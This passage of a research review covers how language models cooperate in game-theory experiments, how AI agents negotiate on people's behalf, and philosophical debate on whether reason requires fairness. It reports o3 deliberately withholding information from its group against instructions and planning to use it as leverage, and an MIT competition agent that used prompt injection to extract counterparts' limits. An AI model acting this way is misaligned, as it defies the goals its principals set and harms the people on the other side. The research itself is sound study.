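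Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets nothing.

- With repetition, the same partners play again with probability 0.8 and can see the last three rounds. The grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game from a continuation probability of 0.5.
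- With reputation, partners change every round, but players can see what a new partner did recently. A second version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them according to a published rule, such as cooperating if both players delegate and defecting otherwise. Under that rule, delegating never earns less than defecting, and earns 2 points instead of 1 when the partner delegates.
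- With contracts, players agree to payments that depend on what each of them does. If a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points whatever the partner does, while defecting earns 1.

The models themselves proposed the mediators' rules and the contracts, then voted on them. In the table, 0 is what players earn on average if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, a calculation in which models that earn more become more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not apply this calculation to reputation.

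| Change to the games | Average earnings with all models equally common | Average earnings after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four changes can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although universal defection remains an equilibrium. Reputation worked worst because the models did not reward a good record. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

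The models almost never cited a dislike of inequality to justify their choices. They usually cited their own earnings and what others would do in equilibrium, which are the reasons a selfish expert would have for cooperating. Extended reasoning again made little difference. When games were repeated, for example, Gemini 3 Flash earned 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without.

Contracts raised total earnings, but some models earned more than others. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A rule that makes cooperation profitable may still let some players exploit others.

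Selection favoured cooperation once the rules rewarded it, but the calculation only changed how common the six models were. It could not introduce a new model that was better at exploiting the rest.

### Selection within small groups

Selection can also favour the least cooperative model. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game modelled on efforts to prevent climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a known probability.

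The researchers tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly 2 in every round. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each round until the last, when it contributed nothing. One copy of Qwen3-235B caused a group with five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to miss the target in 19 of 30 games.

Within any group, agents that contribute less keep more. As a result, Qwen3-235B became the most common model when Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in a population of only six agents. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups formed by this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models.

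In a population of 30 agents playing in randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was moderate or high. A model that lets its group fail can still earn more than its partners, but it may earn less than agents in groups that succeed.

### Failing to help when helping is free

Some models withhold help even when they lose nothing by helping and researchers tell them to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model complete tasks over 20 rounds. Each task required information that other agents held. Agents could request and send information without penalty, and senders kept their own copy. The researchers told the agents to maximise the whole group's revenue.

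With perfect play, a group completes about 204 tasks. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that figure, Claude Sonnet 4 65% and o3-mini 50%. Groups of o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, reached only 17%. Across all eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with performance, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

Yadav and colleagues separated unwillingness to help from lack of skill by automating half of the exchange. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%.

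Explicit plans to withhold information or use it as bargaining leverage appeared in 39% of o3's private notes, but in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the withholding was deliberate, though some of it may have rested on a mistake. In one note, o3 proposed waiting before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept any information it sent.

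When o3 received a bonus worth 10% of a task's payment for each piece of information it sent, it completed nearly three times as many tasks. Clearer instructions to request, send and submit increased the number of completed tasks by 83%. o3 was therefore already able to complete many more tasks than it did without these changes.

### Instructions

Whether researchers give the models a goal, and which goal they give, explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Li and Shirado, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, stated no goal, so the models acted on their defaults. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models with reasoning switched on tend to maximise expected gains when they have no explicit instructions. Its detailed tests, mostly with the small model Qwen3-4B, involved gambles that didn't affect anyone else's earnings. A model that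 also maximises its own expected gains in a public-goods game will free-ride.

GPT-4o's results suggest the same thing. It contributed in 96% of public-goods games when Li and Shirado gave it no goal, and in about 20% when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points. But Tewolde and colleagues also had it reason before answering and used different payoffs.

Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of the goal by adding a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions out of 40 units when the wording was otherwise neutral. When there is no risk of catastrophe, contributing benefits nobody. Contributing nothing also maximizes a player's average earnings at a 10% risk, but at 90%, players earn more on average if they reach the target by contributing equal shares.

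| Model | No goal, no risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal nearly eliminated pointless contributions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and greatly reduced those by Qwen3-235B. Without a stated goal, the models seem to have contributed an equal share out of habit, which would look like fairness in most other games. These contributions can't have been generosity, because they helped no one.

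Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly changed its contributions between low and high risk. Lack of knowledge does not seem to explain why the others did not. In games with no stated goal, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly identified the strategy with the higher average payoff at each risk level when asked separately, yet their contributions barely changed. Strong risk aversion might explain contributing to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but not contributing when there is no risk.

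Instructions can't explain all the results. o3 withheld information despite an instruction to help the group. When Li and Shirado gave the same prompts to two other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking cooperated in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking cooperated in 3%.

### Developers' training

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer trains it to give helpful and considerate answers, and each company does this differently. Affonso thinks these differences explain why models from different companies have similar strategic skill but cooperate at different rates. The evidence is a correlation, and companies don't publish enough about their training to test the explanation properly. Cooperation also varies widely among OpenAI's models, so a company's approach may not produce a consistent level of cooperation.

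Comparisons between two companies' models are especially hard to interpret. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* reports that Qwen2.5-7B free-rides while Llama3-8B cooperates, and attributes the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning. But the comparison covers only two models, so differences in their training could explain the result equally well.

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long-term consequences of choices in a public-goods game. When the model could see 80 earlier rounds, training raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points in four games, three of which were not part of the training. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever the reasoning. In either case, it cooperated more without becoming less able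 to reason.

Training may also explain why recent models defect without reasoning first. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train even their ordinary models on text produced by reasoning models. An ordinary model could then reach the same answer as a reasoning model without writing out the steps.

Cooperation changes so much from one model version to the next that these results may not apply to later models. The newest models tested are GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Huynh and colleagues chose as examples of models that companies might run in large numbers. The evidence that reasoning sharply reduces cooperation comes mainly from models released in 2024 and early 2025.

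### Recall of textbook answers

Models have probably read many explanations of why rational players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so reasoning could lower cooperation simply by leading them to recall that answer. To guard against such recall, Li and Shirado did not tell their models that the public-goods game would repeat, because the models might have read that cooperation is best in that case. Tewolde and colleagues similarly suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because the game is so common in training data.

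Memorisation alone doesn't explain the newer models' behaviour well. When de Melo and colleagues kept the cover story but changed the payoffs to make cooperation more profitable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time, whereas a model that had only memorised the usual answer would have defected. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, Gemini 3 Pro also usually cooperated until near the end, although the textbook solution is to defect from the first round.

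The mediators in CoopEval are another useful test because Tewolde and colleagues believe nobody had tried them with language models before. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the rules that models proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate to the mediator. The models may have drawn on the extensive game theory literature on mediators, but they still had to adapt it to each game's payoffs.

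Older models may have relied more on familiar patterns. They cooperated only about 60% of the time when cooperation was more profitable, and their explanations often focused on matching the partner. Some of the cooperation that disappeared as models improved may therefore have come from misunderstanding the game, as it did for many people in public-goods experiments.

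## Language-model agents that bargain for people

The games in the previous section had fixed moves, but in an ordinary sale people describe what they have, make offers and argue over terms. Some now leave this work to AI agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses such agents to negotiate with thousands of its suppliers. A more capable agent might make a deal better for both sides, take more from the other side, or both. In most experiments, the stronger of two agents from the same developer gets the better price, but the advantage is less reliable between agents from different developers.

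### Creating surplus and dividing it

Suppose Mia would sell her bike for $40 or more, and Leo would pay at most $100. The surplus, which is the total gain from trading, is $60. At a price of $65, Mia gains $25, or 42% of the surplus, and Leo gains the other $35. A better agent might get Mia $85, but that would only move $20 from Leo to her. If her agent demands too much and Leo walks away, both gain nothing.

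Negotiators can also increase the surplus by changing the terms. If new brakes are worth $30 to Leo and Mia can fit them for $10, including them raises the surplus to $80. At a price of $85 with brakes, Mia gains $35 and Leo gains $45, so both do better than at $65 without brakes. Skilled negotiators can therefore benefit both sides when they save a deal or find better terms. When a deal is certain and only the price is left to settle, skill can only shift money from one side to the other.

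### A market run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which Claude agents traded belongings of the company's employees for a week. Each of the 69 volunteers received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled in a chat program without consulting anyone.

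The same people and goods appeared in four parallel markets. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants did not know that the models differed. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

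For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken bike when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Participants got their agents at random, so differences between the participants can't easily explain the gap. But the deals were not randomized, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have done better partly by finding better opportunities.

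Sales from Opus agents to Haiku agents averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 for sales between two Opus agents. This comparison is weaker because the two groups of deals involved different items.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. That could mean Opus agents created more surplus, but they may have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The real all-Opus market had fewer deals than the other three markets, which averaged about 199, so there is no clear sign that better agents expanded trade. More deals also don't always mean more surplus, since one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

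Participants' instructions about bargaining style made little difference. Some wanted to seem nice to their colleagues, while others asked for hard bargaining. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on selling prices. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less either. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

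### Whether an unnoticed disadvantage is exploitation

Participants later reviewed their results from all four markets, still without knowing which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 meant fair. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. An average near 4 doesn't show that people considered each deal fair, because ratings of deals as unfair to buyers and as unfair to sellers can cancel out.

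Twenty-eight participants had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus, and 11 preferred those with Haiku. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so a moderate preference could easily have gone undetected. Still, Anthropic's conclusion that people did not notice their disadvantage is plausible. The disadvantage would be even harder to notice in an ordinary market, where people see only one result.

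A seller who gets a higher price because the buyer has a weaker agent gains from the buyer's weaker position, which can count as exploitation in the sense used here. The buyer loses the same amount whether or not they notice. But the buyer may still be better off than without the deal, and nobody in Project Deal chose a stronger agent or knew that they had one. The case for exploitation would be stronger if a company deliberately used a better agent on customers who couldn't tell. By contrast, when someone hires a skilled lawyer or estate agent, the other side can usually see this and hire their own.

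People do not seem to excuse an unequal division because a model made it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how others would judge decisions in the dictator and ultimatum games. Participants considered dictators' divisions less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. They also thought it more appropriate to reject an ultimatum offer from a model than one from a person. But participants could see how much each side would get, whereas a buyer in a market rarely knows the lowest price the seller would accept.

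Project Deal may understate the stakes in ordinary commerce, because its participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded small items with colleagues. Anthropic also did not make the market especially competitive.

### Overspending and selling at a loss

An earlier experiment used more expensive goods and gave the agents stricter limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers told buyers to get the lowest price within a budget and sellers to make as much profit as they could.

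The researchers compared pairs of unequal negotiators with pairs in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest, represented both sides. Weaker models paid between 1.1% and 2.1% more when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and received between 6.9% and 14.1% less when they sold to it. The choice of agent therefore mattered more for sellers than for buyers, although an extra 2% on a house is still a lot of money.

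The models that bargained hardest did not always earn the most. OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and held its prices well as a seller, but it completed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 balanced price and number of deals better and made the highest total profit, about 13 times that of GPT-3.5.

Some losses came from mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. In one example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an agent with $500 to spend on a phone agreed to pay $900. Other buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and some then agreed to pay more than the retail price. A seller that raises its price after learning the budget is exploiting the buyer's mistake.

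Agents also got smaller discounts when they had larger budgets. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents settling as soon as a price fits the budget. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't complete a valid purchase without a discount. But agents that could afford the full price still had instructions to seek the lowest price.

### More capable models and the size of the surplus

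Project Deal recorded prices but not the surplus from each deal. Liang and Xu could measure the surplus and how it was divided because they chose the value of every possible contract. In 9,840 negotiations between nine models, a seller who could make a product for $30 a unit bargained with a buyer who would resell it for $60. They had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40.

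The quantity determines the surplus, and the payment determines how the buyer and seller split it. Suppose demand is high and follows a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 10. An order of 80 units costs $2,400 to make and brings in about $4,560 on average, allowing for units the buyer sometimes has left over. The surplus is therefore about $2,160, and a payment of $3,480 would split it equally. An order of 60 units would reduce the surplus to about $1,795, whatever the payment. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two levels of demand.

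Liang and Xu grouped the models into three tiers, with one model from each of three developers in every tier. The table shows the results when each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Tier | Models | Share of possible surplus captured | Share after counting the cost of delay | Deals in which one side lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
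| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

More capable models created more surplus, but they also negotiated for longer. The prompts stated how much value a deal would lose with each round, and after subtracting that loss, the flagship models no longer had an advantage. Agents can exchange offers in seconds, so the figures that ignore this loss are probably the better guide unless a person has to approve each offer.

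Every agent also had instructions to reject contracts that would lose it money. Still, one side lost money in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with only 2.9% for the third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini is the only reasoning model of the three, but the other two are also the oldest models in the study, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. In most of the loss-making deals, the buyer overestimated its revenue and agreed to pay too much.

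Liang and Xu also varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned. More reasoning led to quicker agreements but did not significantly change the surplus (before counting delay) or the buyer's share of it. So in this experiment, more reasoning did not make the model take more from its counterpart.

### Who gets the larger share

Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargain with each other to see how a stronger model treats a weaker one. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

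| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 took a larger share than GPT-5-mini would have taken in the same role against the same opponent. Pairs of different models created about as much surplus as pairs of the same model, so GPT-5.2's advantage came at GPT-5-mini's expense. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out longer before agreeing.

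The pattern was less simple when flagship models from different developers met. The next table shows each model's average share against the other two.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | about 60% | 27.3% |

Qwen3-Max did poorly as a seller although it was in the top tier. It tended to respond to offers by adding a margin to its costs, while Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. When models bargained with their own copies, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. These differences largely persisted when agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't fully explain them.

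Liang and Xu conclude that a model's developer predicts the division better than its capability does. The evidence is mixed. Swapping which developer's model was the seller changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the corresponding swap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini changed it by about 17. They tested no other pair of unequal models from the same developer. Models in the same tier may also differ in ability, which could explain part of the difference between developers.

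Even so, the results limit what we can infer from Project Deal. Opus and Haiku come from the same developer, and their results fit the pattern that Liang and Xu found for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. This doesn't mean Opus would outbargain a less capable model from another company. Liang and Xu did not test any Claude models, so their rankings don't show whether it would.

### The patience written into the prompt

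Patience was the strongest known influence on the division. An agent with a patience of 0.9 was told in its prompt that a deal made one round later was worth 90% as much, and an agent with a patience of 0.4 was told it was worth 40% as much. Each agent also knew the other's patience. An agent that loses little by waiting can refuse a poor offer, so it has more bargaining power.

When the buyer's patience was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, buyers received 70.9% of the surplus. When the numbers were reversed, they received 40.2%. Game theory predicts shares of about 91% and 13%. The models used their bargaining power but ended closer to an equal split than selfish experts would.

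Liang and Xu used four factors to explain the variation in buyers' shares: patience, capability tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer. Together these explained only 15% of the variation, and patience accounted for 90% of that. Much of the rest could reflect differences between developers, which were not among the four factors, or chance differences between negotiations.

A prompt can describe a user as more or less patient than they are. In Liang and Xu's experiment, when a deal one round later was really worth 70% as much to the seller, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt said 90%. Instructions can therefore affect the division, even though instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference in Project Deal. A request for hard bargaining changes an agent's style, whereas Liang and Xu changed how much the agent was told it would lose by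 waiting, and they told the other side too.

### Warm and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated with one another. The prompts made a considerable difference. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract.

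A language model scored each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests. An agent could score high on both. Warm agents reached agreement more often and left their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but more of their negotiations failed.

Warm agents earned more points overall even though they earned fewer per completed rental or job contract. Suppose a tough agent earns 60 points per deal but reaches a deal in only 70% of negotiations, so it averages 42 points per negotiation. A warm agent that earns 50 points per deal and reaches a deal in 90% of negotiations averages 45. Warmth had no significant effect on the joint value of completed contracts, so warm agents seem to have created surplus mainly by avoiding failed negotiations.

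These are correlations, and people who write warm prompts may also give better advice about bargaining. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a more direct test in which researchers would vary an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, suggests that warmth matters less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating even with a rude counterpart.

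One strategic agent created a lot of surplus and also took a lot of it. Its prompt instructed it to think privately about its goals, its limits, the other side's likely priorities and possible strategies before negotiating. It earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations, ranked in the top few per cent for joint value and received the second-highest satisfaction ratings from its counterparts.

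Another successful agent exploited its counterparts through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message so that another AI system follows them. This led its counterparts to reveal the offers they were prepared to make, and the agent then pressed for terms at least that good. It was among the best at claiming value for itself, but its counterparts' satisfaction ratings were among the lowest 12%. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so the agent did not have to deal again with counterparts it had exploited.

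### Knowing what the other side wants

Agents can also fail to take advantage of information they have. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A skilled seller could use this list to offer the buyer a prized feature in return for a higher price.

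The researchers scored each side's result from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information helped. The share of failed negotiations also rose, from 13% to 22%.

The seller often identified the buyer's priorities correctly in its written reasoning, then tended to give the buyer what it wanted without getting much in return. Generosity probably doesn't explain this, because copies of the same model tended to withhold what the other side wanted when they were buyers. The final price also depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. *LLM Rationalis*, a comparison of four models with human negotiators, similarly found that models stuck to extreme positions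 whatever their bargaining power. It also reported that better models were no better at negotiating, contrary to the results of Project Deal.

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already tried to supply the missing strategy in *Game-theoretic LLM*. They designed workflows, or fixed sequences of reasoning steps, to guide models through games and negotiations. This is roughly like teaching people backward induction. According to Cosentino and colleagues, the workflows improved results in tasks such as Deal or No Deal, in which two agents divide items they value differently.

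Hua and colleagues also studied negotiations in which only one agent had the workflow, and asked whether an agent should adopt it. The choice is strategic because a method that works well when both sides use it can harm someone who uses it alone. Suppose a method tells agents to state their limits honestly and split the difference. If Mia and Leo's agents both follow it, the bike sells for $70 and each side gains $30. If Leo's agent instead claims that he can pay only $60, the price falls to $50. Their combined gain is still $60, but Mia gets $10 of it and Leo gets $50.

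Cosentino and colleagues tried a simpler aid. Before each offer, both agents had to name something to concede, something to ask for in return and a specific trade. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, this did not bring deals closer to the best available ones, and the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. The individual trades looked sensible, but the agents did not combine them into a plan for the whole negotiation. The successful planning agent in the MIT competition worked through its strategy before it started negotiating. But the researchers singled out that agent from hundreds because it had done well, so its success is weak evidence that planning would help other agents as much.

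## The view that reason requires fairness

Some philosophers hold that a clever person who exploits a stranger has reasoned badly as well as done wrong. They argue for this in two main ways. David Gauthier, responding to a problem raised by Thomas Hobbes, began with self-interest and argued that people who accept moral limits do better for themselves. Immanuel Kant and many later philosophers began with impartiality and argued that a reason for one person must also count for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* distinguishes contractarians such as Gauthier, who base morality on mutual advantage, from contractualists, inspired by Kant, who base it on principles that people can justify to one another.

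### Hobbes's Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever breaking it benefits him. Suppose two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest. Once the first has helped, the second gains nothing more by keeping the agreement. If the first farmer foresees this, neither helps and both lose part of their crops.

Hobbes replied to the Foole that nobody will make agreements with a known cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) treats this as an early version of the argument that repeated interaction supports cooperation. The argument gives the Foole no reason to keep an agreement if he can break it in secret or will never need anyone's trust again.

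Gauthier wanted an answer for those cases too. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two kinds of people, neither of whom needs to care about anyone else. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever earns the most, given what others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, provided the result is nearly fair and leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated. She keeps an agreement with a cooperative partner even if the partner has already done their part and nobody would find out if she cheated. Towards everyone else, she behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

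The prisoner's dilemma in Frank and colleagues' experiment paid $2 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and $3 to a lone defector, whose partner got nothing. If players couldn't tell each other's dispositions, straightforward maximisers would do better, because they would earn $3 from a cooperating partner while constrained maximisers would earn only $2. If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximisers would cooperate only with each other and earn $2 each, while players in every other pair would earn $1 each. Being a constrained maximiser would then never reduce a player's earnings and would sometimes raise them.

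### How well people must read each other

Real people are neither transparent nor unreadable. Gauthier called them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions with less than certainty but better than by guessing. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's calculation of when constrained maximisation pays for such people. A player gets 1 for exploiting a partner, u″ for mutual cooperation, u′ when neither cooperates, and 0 when a partner exploits them. The calculation also needs three probabilities:

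- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she fails to recognise him but he recognises her, so that he exploits her.
- r is the probability that a randomly chosen person is a constrained maximiser.

Everyone can expect u′ unless they cooperate successfully or one exploits the other. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ when she cooperates with someone like herself and loses u′ when a partner exploits her, so she expects

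u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ when he exploits someone, so he expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The constrained maximiser does better if rp(u″ − u′) is greater than rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the risk of meeting an exploiter, which grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

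On Gauthier's scale, the payoffs in Frank and colleagues' game are u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3. If half the population are constrained maximisers, the threshold is 3, which means two constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as a constrained maximiser is to be exploited by an exploiter she meets. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, the threshold rises to 11.

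Strangers may not read each other that well. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many experiments on lie detection and found that people correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. If people judge dispositions with the same accuracy, and independently of each other, then p is 0.61 × 0.61, or about 0.37, and q is 0.53 × 0.61, or about 0.32. The ratio of p to q is only about 1.15.

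A ratio of 1.15 would be enough in Proto and colleagues' game, where defecting against a cooperator gains just 2 points, but only if about 90% of people were constrained maximisers. People probably judge their friends and colleagues more accurately than participants in a lie-detection experiment judge strangers. In another 1993 study, Frank, Gilovich and Regan found that students who had talked for half an hour predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance.

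The economist Ken Binmore rejects Gauthier's assumption. In *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006), he calls the belief that people reliably reveal their intentions the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and says that any newspaper contains accounts of successful deceit. Gauthier answered that people should get better at detecting insincerity, but straightforward maximisers have just as much reason to get better at faking sincerity.

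A partner who can read intentions may also make cooperation rational without Gauthier's new kind of agent. *Translucent Players* (2016) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting saves c, but loses b if the partner was going to cooperate, notices the switch and defects too. If the probability is β that the partner was going to cooperate and α that the partner would notice the switch, cooperating is the better choice when αβb > c. In Frank and colleagues' game, b is $2 and c is $1, so someone who is 80% sure that the partner plans to cooperate should cooperate only if the chance of the partner noticing is above 62.5%.

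Even if players could see each other's dispositions perfectly, the fairest disposition might not do best. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson described a "reciprocal cooperator", who cooperates only when that is necessary to secure the partner's cooperation. This player cooperates with constrained maximisers but exploits unconditional cooperators, earning $3 from them instead of $2. So if self-interest determines which disposition is rational, the rational choice seems to be one that exploits the most trusting people.

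Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to one person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, nobody can treat r as fixed, because it depends on what the others choose.

### Dispositions that pay and acts that don't

Even if it is in a person's interest to become a constrained maximiser, it may not be rational to act like one when an opportunity to cheat arises. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, makes this objection with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One hopes to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless the second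 hands over a coconut.

Gauthier at first held that if someone had good reason to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. On that view, it is rational for the victim to refuse to hand over the coconut and die. Gauthier later added that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. Parfit replies that the disposition to ignore threats might have saved the victim's life some time ago. It would then have done him more good than harm overall, so refusing and dying would still be rational under Gauthier's revised rule.

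If Gauthier instead required the disposition to be beneficial at the time of acting, he could no longer show that keeping a promise is always rational. Being trustworthy helps people when they are negotiating an agreement, but once the other side has done its part, they may do better to lose that disposition just long enough to break the promise secretly.

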